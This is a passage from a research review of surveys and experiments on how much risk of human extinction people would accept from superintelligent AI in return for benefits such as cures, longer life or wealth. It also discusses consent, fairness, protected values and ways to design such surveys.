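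Adding ageing and death to a list of cures therefore makes the benefit larger and, for some people, less attractive. To study size alone, a researcher would have to compare benefits of the same kind, such as a cure for one million patients and a cure for 100 million.

### What people want

The online polls of Americans that found 6% support for building superintelligence also covered several benefits that enthusiasts hope it will bring. Each poll had between 200 and 500 respondents, so the margin of error is roughly four to seven percentage points.

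| Question, in brief | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Would you choose to live forever in perfect health and youth? | 66% | 14% |
| Would the world be better if everyone worked only as they wished and lived well, with robots doing the rest? | 51% | 25% |
| The same, but with goods that appear by magic | 38% | 34% |
| Would it be good if everyone earned ten times as much, after inflation? | 39% | 19% |
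| Would you want to be preserved after death and revived decades later to live forever? | 27% | 46% |

The pollster had expected at least 80% of people to favour a world of robots, abundance and freely chosen work, but only 51% did. He suspected that the robots had reminded people of losing their jobs, so he replaced them with magic that took nothing from anyone, but support fell further. A plain offer of ten times the income won no more support, though fewer people opposed it and about four in ten were unsure.

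Several things could explain this lukewarm response. Some people find purpose in work and may fear what others would do without it. Some may expect prices to rise with incomes, even when the question rules that out. Others may care about being better off than their neighbours, which a tenfold rise in everyone's income would not achieve. An offer of free wealth may also sound like a trick.

Given these reactions, someone who refuses a trade-off may not be unusually afraid of extinction. In the formal models, people always want more consumption, if only slightly. But someone who thinks a world of plenty would be no better than today's has a break-even risk of zero for it, and would refuse it even at a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

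Endless life may have been popular partly because of how the question was asked. Respondents decided only for themselves, and the pollster told them they could change their minds if they got bored. The questions about abundance concerned everyone, so respondents had to think about its effects on society. Some people who would choose to live forever may not want everyone else to, and AI is unlikely to make endless life available to only one person. When a separate poll asked whether technology to greatly extend healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, 35% said yes and 35% said no.

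Respondents who disliked the idea of endless life mostly mentioned overpopulation and inequality. The pollster ran another version that told people to assume both problems were solved, and the results barely changed. Perhaps respondents did not believe the assurance, or had given a respectable reason for a feeling they could not explain. Either way, telling people in a survey on extinction risk to assume that a benefit's problems are solved probably won't remove their doubts about it.

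### How wording changes the appeal of a longer life

Other surveys have found much less enthusiasm for long lives. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slow ageing and let them live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no. It seems odd that fewer people would want to live to 120 than forever, since living forever includes living to 120.

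The promise of health is the most likely explanation. People have seen what life is like at 90, and "120" may suggest 30 more years of it, while "perfect health and youth" rules out frailty. Another survey, which guaranteed physical and mental health, got a result close to the 66%. "Medical treatments" may also bring to mind side effects and bills, unlike "the option to live forever". The freedom to stop also removes the fear of being trapped in a life one no longer enjoys.

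Pew's survey and the recent polls were conducted more than a decade apart with different samples, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from each phrase. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning respondents to one of three offers: 20 more years of life, 20 more healthy years, or 20 more healthy years with the freedom to decline them. If Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe for 20 more years imagined spending them in a nursing home, their refusal is weak evidence of how they would answer a better offer.

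### Health against wealth

People seem to like the idea of AI that cures the sick more than AI that makes people rich. On a scale from −100 to +100, the German participants in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* gave "improves our health" the most positive overall rating of all 71 statements about AI, at +23.8. "Raises our standard of living" got only +3.4, and "increases the wealth of many people" got a slightly negative rating of −9.5.

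Bryson Gillette's respondents also preferred cures to growth as a reason for developing expert-level AI, by 83% to 70%. For superhuman AI the order was reversed, with 66% saying that creating abundance and eliminating scarcity was a good reason to develop it and 58% saying the same of ending disease, ageing and death. "Eliminating scarcity" may make people think of feeding the hungry, which sounds better than multiplying everyone's income by ten, including that of the rich.

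Describing the benefits as "an end to disease" and "an end to poverty" could therefore produce quite different results from describing them as "endless life" and "vast wealth", even if an AI would deliver all four together. Kruger's scenario uses the second, more extravagant pair. If some voters find it less attractive than the first, the vote on his scenario may understate the risk they would accept for a world without disease or poverty.

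### Whether people believe the promise

A trade-off question usually presents the benefit as certain if humanity survives. Respondents who doubt this should accept less risk. Suppose that a person thinks the benefit has a probability *q* of arriving if the AI does not kill everyone, and that otherwise life goes on as now. In the worked example, the gamble is then worth:

(1 − *p*) × [*q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × 6]

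Here *p* is the extinction risk, *S* is the value of success and 6 is the value of present life. If the promised benefit is a doubling of remaining life, *S* is 12, and the break-even risk falls quickly as belief weakens:

| Believed chance that the longer life arrives | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

Someone who would accept almost even odds of extinction if they fully trusted the promise would narrowly refuse Kruger's 10% risk if they thought the promise had a 10% chance of coming true. Unless the survey asks how likely respondents think the promise is to come true, the researcher would wrongly conclude that this person cares a great deal about extinction or very little about living longer.

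Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely various predictions about AI were to come true at some point. Sixty percent thought it likely that AI would become advanced enough to help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, but only 15% of the sample called this very likely. Fifty-three percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, including 20% who called it very likely.

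At least 13% of respondents must have expected both the cures and the destruction. They may think the cures will come first. But Yahoo/YouGov did not ask whether the cures would be worth the danger, so nobody knows how many of these people would accept both.

Many of the answers were probably not firm beliefs. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must have called both likely, though the two predictions are hard to reconcile. Some people may call any prediction "somewhat likely" if it sounds plausible on its own.

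People in that 53% who cannot set this view aside may refuse a stated 1% risk because of it. Believing in the danger and disbelieving in the benefit would both make people more likely to answer "no".

How strong people's fears appear also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That is lower than the 53% who thought AI was likely to do so, even though "a technology" also includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The samples were different, but people can also expect a disaster in the distant future without worrying about it now.

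Germans were more doubtful about extreme outcomes, at least within ten years. On a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), participants in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* gave +19.7 to better health through AI, −18.4 to AI increasing the wealth of many people and −19.8 to the destruction of humanity. They were about as sceptical of the wealth as of the destruction, so an offer of vast wealth in exchange for a risk of extinction would have involved two outcomes they considered unlikely.

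Across the 71 statements, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how likely people thought a development was and how positively they felt about it. A survey therefore can't use one measure as a substitute for the other.

### How perceived risk and benefit shape opinions of AI

The German researchers also examined how perceived risk and perceived benefit combine in people's overall opinion. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements. The researchers averaged the ratings of each statement and looked for the formula that best predicted how positive people felt about it. Leaving out a small term that was not statistically significant, the result on the scale from −100 to +100 was approximately:

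overall rating = 1 + 0.67 × perceived benefit − 0.49 × perceived risk

If people rated one statement 10 points more beneficial than another, they felt about 7 points more positive about it. If they rated it 10 points riskier, they felt about 5 points less positive. Benefit counted about 1.4 times as much as risk. The researchers' model accounts for 96.5% of the variation between statements, which is very high for a survey, partly because averaging over many people removes most of their disagreements.

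Treating the two coefficients as an exchange rate between danger and reward leads to an absurd result. Participants gave "destroys humanity" a perceived risk of 42.3, which lowers the overall rating by 21 points, and "improves our health" a perceived benefit of 31.1, which raises it by 21 points. By this arithmetic, better health would exactly make up for the danger that AI destroys humanity.

No participant agreed to such a bargain. They rated each statement separately, without being given any probabilities. The scale also stops at 100, so a person who thinks extinction is a million times worse than loneliness could not say so. The formula treats the end of humanity like any other item on the list and predicts an overall rating of −39 for it, close to the −43 that people gave. The formula describes how people form quick opinions about AI, but it does not show the highest chance of extinction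 they would accept.

Survey participants tended to rate developments as less useful the riskier they thought they were, with a correlation between risk and usefulness of −0.52 across statements and −0.64 across people. A general liking or dislike of AI may influence both ratings. If so, promising a bigger benefit in a trade-off study could make the danger seem smaller. More people would then accept the gamble because they believed the risk was lower than stated, even though their maximum acceptable risk hadn't changed. Researchers could check for this by offering groups different benefits at the same stated risk, then asking each group how large it thinks the risk is.

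Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship between the risks and benefits of their 30 technologies, and neither did the 1978 survey. But in both studies one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so one person's general feeling about a technology could not affect both scores.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. So an expert and a member of the public could agree on how dangerous and how useful an AI would be and still disagree about whether it was good. The results don't show whether experts would also accept a higher chance of extinction, because the experts, like the public, were not given any odds.

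## Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, but a cure or new wealth might reach only some people. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the winner of the race to build advanced AI faces the same catastrophic risks as everyone else, although the gains may be extremely unequal. Two respondents could therefore agree on the size of the risk and the value of the benefit but give opposite answers because only one expects to receive the benefit.

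### Four groups of beneficiaries

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise add 32 billion years of healthy life. That comes to four more years for each of the eight billion people alive. The same total could instead give 80 more years each to 400 million people, or one person in 20.

Whether the gamble seems acceptable depends on who receives those years and what the respondent cares about. In the table below, self-interest means that a person with 40 years left compares their own expected years of life with and without the AI. Fairness means that people who bear a danger should share in the reward. Consent means that nobody should face a serious risk of death from a project they have not agreed to.

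| Who gains | Gain per person | Self-interest | Fairness | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent and other winners of a worldwide lottery (400 million people) | 80 years | Yes, up to a 67% risk | No, because 19 people in 20 get only the danger | No, unless the losers agree |
| The respondent's country (400 million people) | 80 years | Yes, up to a 67% risk | No, for the same reason | No, unless the rest of the world agrees |
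| Everyone alive | 4 years | Yes, up to a 9% risk | Yes | Only if everyone agrees |
| The next eight billion people to be born | 4 years | No, at any risk | Unclear, because the living take the risk and others get the reward | Only if all the living agree |

A lottery winner and a citizen of the favoured country each gain 80 years, and the total gain is the same in both cases. If respondents accept the risk more often for their country than for lottery winners, they probably care more about their compatriots than about strangers.

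Comparing one country with the whole world is harder because the respondent's own gain falls from 80 years to four. Self-interest could explain a drop in acceptance, but a rise would be good evidence that respondents care about fairness, since they would be accepting the risk more often for a much smaller reward. A researcher who changes the number of beneficiaries can keep either the total benefit or each person's share the same, but not both.

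A purely self-interested person has no reason to take a risk for people who are not yet born, although many parents and grandparents would consider it. In economic models, counting future generations can raise or lower the break-even risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Someone who will die within a few decades anyway would lose only those decades, while humanity could lose a much longer future.

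A question about future beneficiaries should also say whether they are human, because a respondent who pictures great-grandchildren is judging a very different trade from one who pictures AIs. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people at AI companies lean toward utilitarianism and that some might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs.

### A gravely ill person and a healthy one

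Conflicts of interest can arise even when a cure is available to everyone. Suppose an AI would cure one fatal disease but has a 5% chance of causing extinction. A 60-year-old with the disease has about one year to live, or 20 with the cure. A healthy 25-year-old can expect to live another 55 years on average. The cure would add six months to that, because they might otherwise die of the disease one day.

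| | Ill person, 60 | Healthy person, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years without the AI | 1 | 55 |
| Expected years if the AI works | 20 | 55.5 |
| Expected years with the 5% risk included | 19 | 52.7 |
| Break-even risk | 95% | 0.9% |

The ill person gains 18 years on average and the healthy person loses 2.3, so they should give opposite answers even if they have the same attitude to risk. Each could decide separately whether to take a risky drug, but a decision to accept extinction risk applies to both.

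One way to decide is to add up everyone's expected years. One ill person's gain offsets the losses of about eight healthy people, so the total rises if more than roughly 11% of the population has the disease. But the healthy majority would then risk their lives mainly for other people's benefit.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain. On some views of fairness, a benefit to the worst off should count for more than an equal benefit to anyone else. If each ill person's years counted double, the 11% in the example would fall to about 6%.

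Bostrom also considers the opposite view, that years beyond about 70 add little because the person has already had a full life. If only the years before 70 count, the disease would have to affect about 21% of people to justify the gamble. He rejects this view because he thinks extra years in old age seem unattractive largely due to the illness, loneliness and loss of independence they now tend to bring, which a successful AI might prevent.

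The conflict between the ill and the healthy shrinks as the promised benefit grows. Bostrom calculates that people would live another 1,400 years on average if AI could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. The break-even risk would then be 99.9% for the ill person and 96% for the healthy one, so both should accept 5%. This assumes that the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. Bostrom doubts that many people feel that way, since few would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

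Healthy people may also misjudge what ill people would risk. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time. Researchers who want to know what gravely ill people would accept therefore have to survey them directly.

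A person's age and health may matter less than their beliefs about the odds. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström mentions that he is 58 and calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, he has more to gain from early superintelligence than a 25-year-old. But Häggström thinks the current risk is well above 10%, so his opposition doesn't show that he would refuse a 5% risk.

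### Risks people choose and risks others impose

A risk is voluntary if a person understands it, can refuse it without great hardship and faces it only because they agreed. Mountaineering is a voluntary risk, while air pollution from a factory is an involuntary risk for its neighbours. Driving to work falls in between, because many people have no other way to get there.

In Kruger's vote, *Should we build ASI*, answering yes helps impose a 10% risk of death on everyone who votes no. People might vote no because they fear dying, because the end of humanity horrifies them, or because they are reluctant to gamble with other people's lives.

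A researcher could separate these motives by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions, with the same benefit for each person and the same 10% risk:

- Only the respondent would die if the gamble failed.
- Everyone on Earth would die, and everyone has agreed to the gamble.
- Everyone on Earth would die, and half of them have refused the gamble.

If acceptance fell between the first two versions, respondents would be treating extinction as worse than their own death. The last two versions differ only in whether a refusal is overridden, so a fall between them would measure how much respondents mind that. However, it is hard to imagine eight billion people agreeing, and some respondents might not believe it.

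### Whether a majority can accept the risk for everyone

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks three passengers from the same family whether he should try to jump a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström notes that the driver at least asks his passengers, while AI companies have asked almost none of the people they may be endangering. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint.

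Suppose two passengers say yes and the third says no. Most people would probably think the driver should stop, or at least let the third passenger out. A majority vote doesn't give the driver permission to risk the third passenger's life, even though it would be enough to choose a radio station.

By the same reasoning, a majority of the world's voters could not make Kruger's gamble acceptable. If 51% of adults voted yes, the other 49% would face a 10% chance of death that they had voted against, children would face it without having had a vote, and nobody could opt out.

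This argument would block far too much. Häggström discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who considered whether the medical rule of informed consent could apply to large engineering projects. If every affected person had a veto, a single objector could block any project that affects many people, and technological progress would halt. Hansson holds that anything weaker than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

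Häggström concludes that societies should not apply the medical rule to projects of this size, but that AI companies still need democratic consent. He has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A well-informed global vote would nearly meet that standard, so his position is less strict than the taxi argument.

Another objection to a universal veto is that people constantly put others at risk without their permission, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu (Decker, *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*). This is a good reply to the view that imposing a risk of death is always wrong, but a weak reply to someone who objects to a 5% or 10% risk, because a single drive to work is far less dangerous and most people endangered by traffic also benefit from roads.

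The size of the risk also depends on what voters have approved, because accepting a risk once does not mean accepting it again every few months with each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against treating such a figure as an acceptable risk for each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

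The most serious reply to the consent argument is that refusing the AI also leads to deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. At that rate, 400 million people die in six and a half years, which equals the expected death toll from a 5% extinction risk. People with fatal diseases did not consent to a ban on the technology that might have saved them. If everyone who might die must consent, then neither building the AI nor refusing it is permissible, and the choice has to be based on some other rule.

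Defenders of the consent argument can answer that killing people is different from failing to save them. Suppose a hospital could cure one patient only by using a gas that has a 5% chance of killing everyone in the building. The other patients may refuse, and few people would say that they had imposed the disease on the patient who then dies. Their refusal would be much harder to defend if the gas endangered nobody else. On this view, sick people have a strong claim to a cure, but not to one that puts unwilling people in serious danger.

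This distinction also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky heart surgery. A heart patient can accept the operation for themselves, but building a superintelligence would be like operating on every patient in the ward, including those who had refused. Bostrom's basic calculation compares average life expectancy with and without the AI, and by that measure a 97% extinction risk would be just about worth taking. By the same measure, it would also be worth killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for people valuing later years less, but an average doesn't measure whether anyone agreed to the risk.

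Surveys could show whether people reason this way, though not which side is right. After a trade-off question, researchers could ask what share of the world's population would have to agree before anyone built the AI. Someone who accepts the risk personally but insists on near-unanimous agreement would vote yes, yet think a narrow majority should not be enough to go ahead.

### Wanting a technology and wanting it governed

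A survey about another technology suggests that people separate what they want for themselves from what they want governments to allow. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025 for *Human Enhancement Technologies*. Each person read about one imaginary treatment to improve ageing skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or memory and concentration. The treatment was either an implant or gene editing, and in some versions the edit would pass to the patient's children.

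The researchers also varied whether the treatment restored people to normal levels or took them beyond, and whether it carried a 1% chance of mild, temporary side effects or of severe, lasting ones, such as neurological damage. Respondents said whether they would use the treatment, then rated how strictly the government should regulate it, from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a complete ban).

About 53% would use the treatment they read about, but few wanted it to be freely available. Some 44% favoured strict regulation and 32% moderate regulation, while 6% wanted a ban and 3% wanted no regulation at all. Several features of the treatment affected personal use and preferred regulation differently:

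| Change in the treatment | Share who would use it | Preferred regulation (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe side effects, not mild ones | Down 5.2 points | Up 0.22 |
| Enhances people beyond normal levels | Down 5.5 points | Up 0.16 |
| Gene editing that passes to children, not an implant | Up 3.2 points | Up 0.15 |
| Protects against infections, not skin ageing | Up 10.4 points | Up 0.16 |
| Improves memory and concentration, not skin | Up 5.2 points | Down 1.05 |

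Protection against infections made people keener to use the treatment and also slightly keener to have it regulated. Someone who plans to use a treatment has a good reason to want the government to check it first. A researcher who asked only about personal use would have concluded that respondents were relaxed about the technology.

Of these features, gene editing that passes to children comes closest to imposing a risk on others. It made respondents slightly more willing to use the treatment but raised their ethical concern by 0.32 points on a ten-point scale. It also increased preferred regulation, but the increase was small and only marginally significant. Editing that affected only the patient had no clear effect on ethical concern or preferred regulation, so respondents were probably thinking of descendants who could not agree to it.

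Respondents who rejected a treatment for infections or memory could say what would change their minds, up to ten more healthy years or a doubled salary. About 28% of everyone who read about these treatments said they would refuse whatever the benefit. Some of them may have wanted more than the scale allowed, such as 20 more healthy years. The share who would refuse whatever the benefit rose by 8.2 points if the treatment took people beyond normal levels, compared with 3.5 points if it had severe side effects.

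Yet only about 13% of the people who would always refuse wanted a ban. Most were willing to let others use a treatment they would never use themselves. This tolerance probably wouldn't extend to an AI that might cause extinction, because everyone would bear that risk, whereas the side effects of an implant fall on the person who chose it.

For an AI trade-off, "Would you take this risk for a cure?" and "Should anyone be allowed to build this AI?" are different questions. A person who is ill may accept the risk for themselves but oppose building the AI because other people are not ill. Immordino and colleagues varied only the severity of side effects, not their probability, and their examples did not include death. Their results therefore don't measure the highest extinction risk that people would accept.

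### Experiments that vary who benefits

No published experiment appears to have varied who benefits from AI while holding the risk of extinction fixed. In the closest studies, the technology threatens jobs, incomes or health.

Immordino and colleagues ran a small test of whether the regulation people want depends on who benefits. Some respondents read that an implant for memory and concentration would mainly help people in work that requires a college education, others that it would mainly help people with high-school skills, and others that it would help workers in general. The three groups wanted almost the same amount of regulation of the implant, between 1.08 and 1.16 points less than for a cosmetic treatment.

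When college-level workers gained, respondents were more likely than with the cosmetic treatment to think that moving up in society would become harder. The study found no such effect when high-school-level workers gained. Immordino and colleagues conclude that people's responses depend on who benefits, but they compared each version only with the cosmetic treatment, not with the other two versions. The differences between the versions are small relative to the uncertainty, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

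A larger experiment was about companies that replace workers with machines. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. One group saw tables that randomly varied the effects on prices and on the jobs and wages of high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Respondents then judged how fair the company's decision was.

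Price cuts of 20% to 50% affected these judgments more than anything else. Job losses and wage cuts made automation seem less fair, but wage rises made little difference. Lower prices reach every customer, possibly including the respondent, so people may have liked them because the gains were widespread or because they hoped to save money themselves. Magistro and colleagues also varied the product (cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines), which made no apparent difference to how fair people found the decision. Researchers could test for self-interest more directly by checking whether price cuts matter less for products that respondents never buy, such as planes.

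Other experiments vary broader effects on society. *The US public perspective on what should influence neuroenhancement policies* (Hendriks, 2024) examined whether effects such as worse inequality change support for allowing drugs and devices that improve the brain. In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution* (Vesely and Amaris, 2025), 750 participants chose between income distributions, in some cases after learning that AI had caused the initial differences. Neither experiment asked people to accept a risk of death in return for a benefit.

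Research on welfare payments shows that an average can hide differences in people's preferences when a decision affects some of them much more than others. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether an AI should decide benefit claims if it worked faster than officials but wrongly rejected more people. In a representative American sample, respondents would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

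Claimants were less willing to use the AI than other people, by about six points on a 100-point scale in both countries. They were only a fifth of the American sample, so the average mostly reflected people whom the errors would not affect. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the British study paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views fairly accurately.

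People were not randomly assigned to be claimants, so differences in age, income or trust in government could explain part of the gap. Claimants would also have received the faster decisions, so they had more to gain as well as more to lose. Still, the results are a reason to report ill and healthy people's answers separately in any survey about AI and cures. Most people in a national sample will be fairly healthy, and they may be wrong about what patients want.

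Another problem for an experiment on extinction risk is that respondents may not believe what they are told about who benefits. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Of the respondents whom Immordino and colleagues asked in advance, about 45% expected enhancement technologies to benefit mainly the wealthy, and 27% expected them to be open to everyone.

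If a survey describes a cure for "everyone in the world", many respondents may still assume only the rich would get it, so the researcher should ask them afterwards who they think would really receive it.

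## Whether people will trade extinction risk at all

Some people may refuse an AI that could cause extinction no matter what it offers or who benefits. Their maximum acceptable risk is zero, so a higher estimate from a survey would be a misreading of their answers. Psychologists have studied such refusals since the 1990s, though mostly in questions about forests, endangered species and human organs.

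### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people refuse to trade for other things, especially money. Someone with a protected value for old forests, for example, says that no economic gain could justify cutting one down. They proposed that such values come from rules about what a person may do rather than from judgments of how bad the results would be. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, mention people who think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest.

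If protected values are rules about actions, people who refuse to trade should also consider a small violation as wrong as a large one, feel that the rule binds them personally, see it as a moral obligation, get angry at the idea of a trade, and deny that anyone has to make one. Baron and Spranca found in five studies that these tendencies were correlated with refusal. This held even when the researchers could not tell which value a participant was rating, so a wish to look principled cannot fully explain the correlation.

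*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to weigh against ordinary goods. A trade-off is taboo if it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child against money, and tragic if it sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another. On this account, people object to the comparison itself. A parent who seriously works out what price they would sell their child for has failed as a parent, even if they then turn the money down.

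In one experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged ordinary deals, such as paying a house cleaner, and deals in votes, transplant organs or the right to adopt a child. Outrage averaged 2.68 on a seven-point scale for the ordinary deals and 4.48 for the others. Libertarian students barely minded either kind, so what counts as taboo varies between communities.

In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on saving a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Participants were angriest at a director who thought for a long time and chose the equipment and salaries (5.7). They were also angrier at a director who saved Johnny after long thought (3.4) than at one who saved him at once (1.5). When the choice was between Johnny and another sick child, they preferred a director who took his time.

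A respondent may therefore see accepting extinction risk in return for wealth as a taboo trade-off, but accepting the same risk in return for cures as a tragic one, because lives are at stake on both sides. Respondents could then be more willing to accept the risk for cures for a reason that has little to do with the size of the benefit. Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as tragic or routine. Respondents who reject the risk when offered "wealth" might therefore accept it when offered "money for hospitals".

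Asking such a question can also change later answers. Among mainstream liberal and conservative students, those who had just read the list of taboo deals were keener to campaign against selling adoption rights than those who had not yet read it. If a survey asks people to consider risking extinction in return for riches and then asks whether they support AI regulation, some may overstate their support to show that they reject the trade. The regulation question should come first, at least for a random half of the sample.

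### Three reasons for saying no

Suppose three people refuse a 10% risk of extinction in return for vast wealth. Anna thinks no benefit could justify such a gamble. Ben would gamble for a large enough benefit, but thinks this one is too small for the risk. Carla does not believe the scenario, perhaps because she thinks the real risk is 50% or that the wealth would never reach her.

Only Anna has a protected value, but all three would give the same answer to a fixed-odds question, even though Ben may trade quite freely. In the earlier worked example, someone who gets little from extra consumption had a break-even risk of 8% for a 50-fold rise in it, so they would refuse a 10% risk and accept a 5% one. A "no" at 10%, even from a majority, therefore cannot show that people refuse to trade extinction risk at all.

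Carla's refusal is a protest answer because she is not weighing the terms the survey gave her. The forum reader who rejected the poll's question about doom also gave a protest answer. Economists often treat such answers as a fault in the survey and try to prevent or exclude them. Excluding Carla is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people would accept at the stated odds. But Anna understood the offer and rejected it, so excluding her as well would make the public look more willing to gamble than it is.

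The Australians in Noetel's survey who refused a 1% risk are less likely to have had Ben's reason, because the risk was so low. Their answers don't show whether they had Anna's reason or Carla's.

### Tests that could tell the refusals apart

A researcher could first lower the extinction risk to one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that is eight expected deaths, far fewer than a cure for even a fairly rare disease would prevent. Ben should now accept. Someone who weighs harms against benefits would refuse to double everyone's remaining life at these odds only if they thought extinction was about a billion times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

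However, a person who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk may be treating it as zero rather than weighing it against the benefits. The researcher can check by testing intermediate risks with small and large benefits. Someone who weighs the two should demand a larger benefit as the risk rises from one in a billion to one in a million and then one in a thousand. Someone who rounds small risks down to zero will accept any risk below some threshold and none above it, whatever the benefit.

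A group told that the risk is zero would again show how many people refuse for other reasons. Suppose that 55% of people refuse when the risk is 10%, 30% when it is one in a billion and 20% when it is zero (invented numbers). The extra 10% of people who refuse at one in a billion, compared with zero, are the clearest candidates for holding a protected value. Some of them may still doubt the stated risk, as Carla does, because it is hard to believe that experts know the odds to one part in a billion.

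The next test is to keep the risk at 10% and raise the benefit. If a person switches from no to yes, they were not refusing on principle. If they keep saying no, the result is harder to interpret, especially when the benefit is wealth, because extra consumption may eventually stop making a person better off. For people who want more healthy years of life, those would be a better benefit to increase.

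Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Baron and Leshner gave 50 people a list of actions, such as exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals, and a choice of explanations. In 38% of answers, participants said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In 28%, they said it was wrong as a general rule but that people should make exceptions if they were sure enough. In 9%, they said that real exceptions exist but people cannot recognise them, and in 7%, that exceptions exist only in imagination. An AI survey could offer the same explanations and add "I don't believe the odds" and "I don't believe the benefit."

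People's stated reasons for rejecting an offer are not always their real reasons. A researcher can test this by changing the offer to meet the objection and asking again. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about Tetlock's research, 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoption, and 60% still did after the researchers addressed their objections. So the stated objections mattered to some people, but a majority had another reason or none they could name.

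The last test is to offer people an AI that removes a larger extinction risk from another source. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, and an AI would prevent this but has a 1% chance of killing everyone itself. Refusing the AI would leave humanity in more danger than accepting it. This test distinguishes two kinds of protected value that the other tests do not. Someone who wants extinction risk to be as low as possible should accept the AI, while someone who thinks nobody may create such a risk should refuse it.

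| Why the person refused a 10% risk | One-in-a-billion risk | Much bigger benefit, same 10% risk | 1% risk that removes a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit was too small | Yes | Possibly yes | Yes |
| Extinction risk must be as low as possible | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody may create a risk of extinction | No | No | No |
| The person did not believe the scenario | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |

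People in the last two rows give the same answers throughout, so only the questions about reasons and beliefs can tell them apart.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that many people would treat the two dangers in the last test differently. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were less willing than others to cause a harm to prevent a greater one. For example, they would accept fewer extinctions from opening a dam to save 20 species of fish. But some people sacrificed a value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain. Such people would find an AI that averts a pandemic more acceptable than one that brings riches at the same risk.

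Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, got the opposite result with environmental scenarios. People with protected values preferred to act, and were more likely to see their value as a duty to act than as a ban on acting. A person who feels a duty to save humanity might therefore insist on building the AI in the last test. Nobody appears to have run that test for extinction, and these results give no firm basis for predicting its outcome.

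How people feel while choosing may also help show whether they are willing to trade extinction risk at all. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can make a choice easier because it rules out the alternatives. In their two experiments, difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns. Someone who finds a trade-off question upsetting but easy may therefore be applying a rule, while someone who finds it hard may be weighing the risks and benefits. A survey could measure both reactions with two extra questions, though people who disbelieve the scenario may also find the choice easy.

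### Whether protected values survive hard cases

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people who say "never" to a trade have not thought about what benefits it could bring. In the first of their seven experiments, 50 students judged 13 actions, such as using baby rabbits to test cosmetics. On average, they called 57% of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify each one, and they managed this for about half. Yet they changed only about 10% of their refusals.

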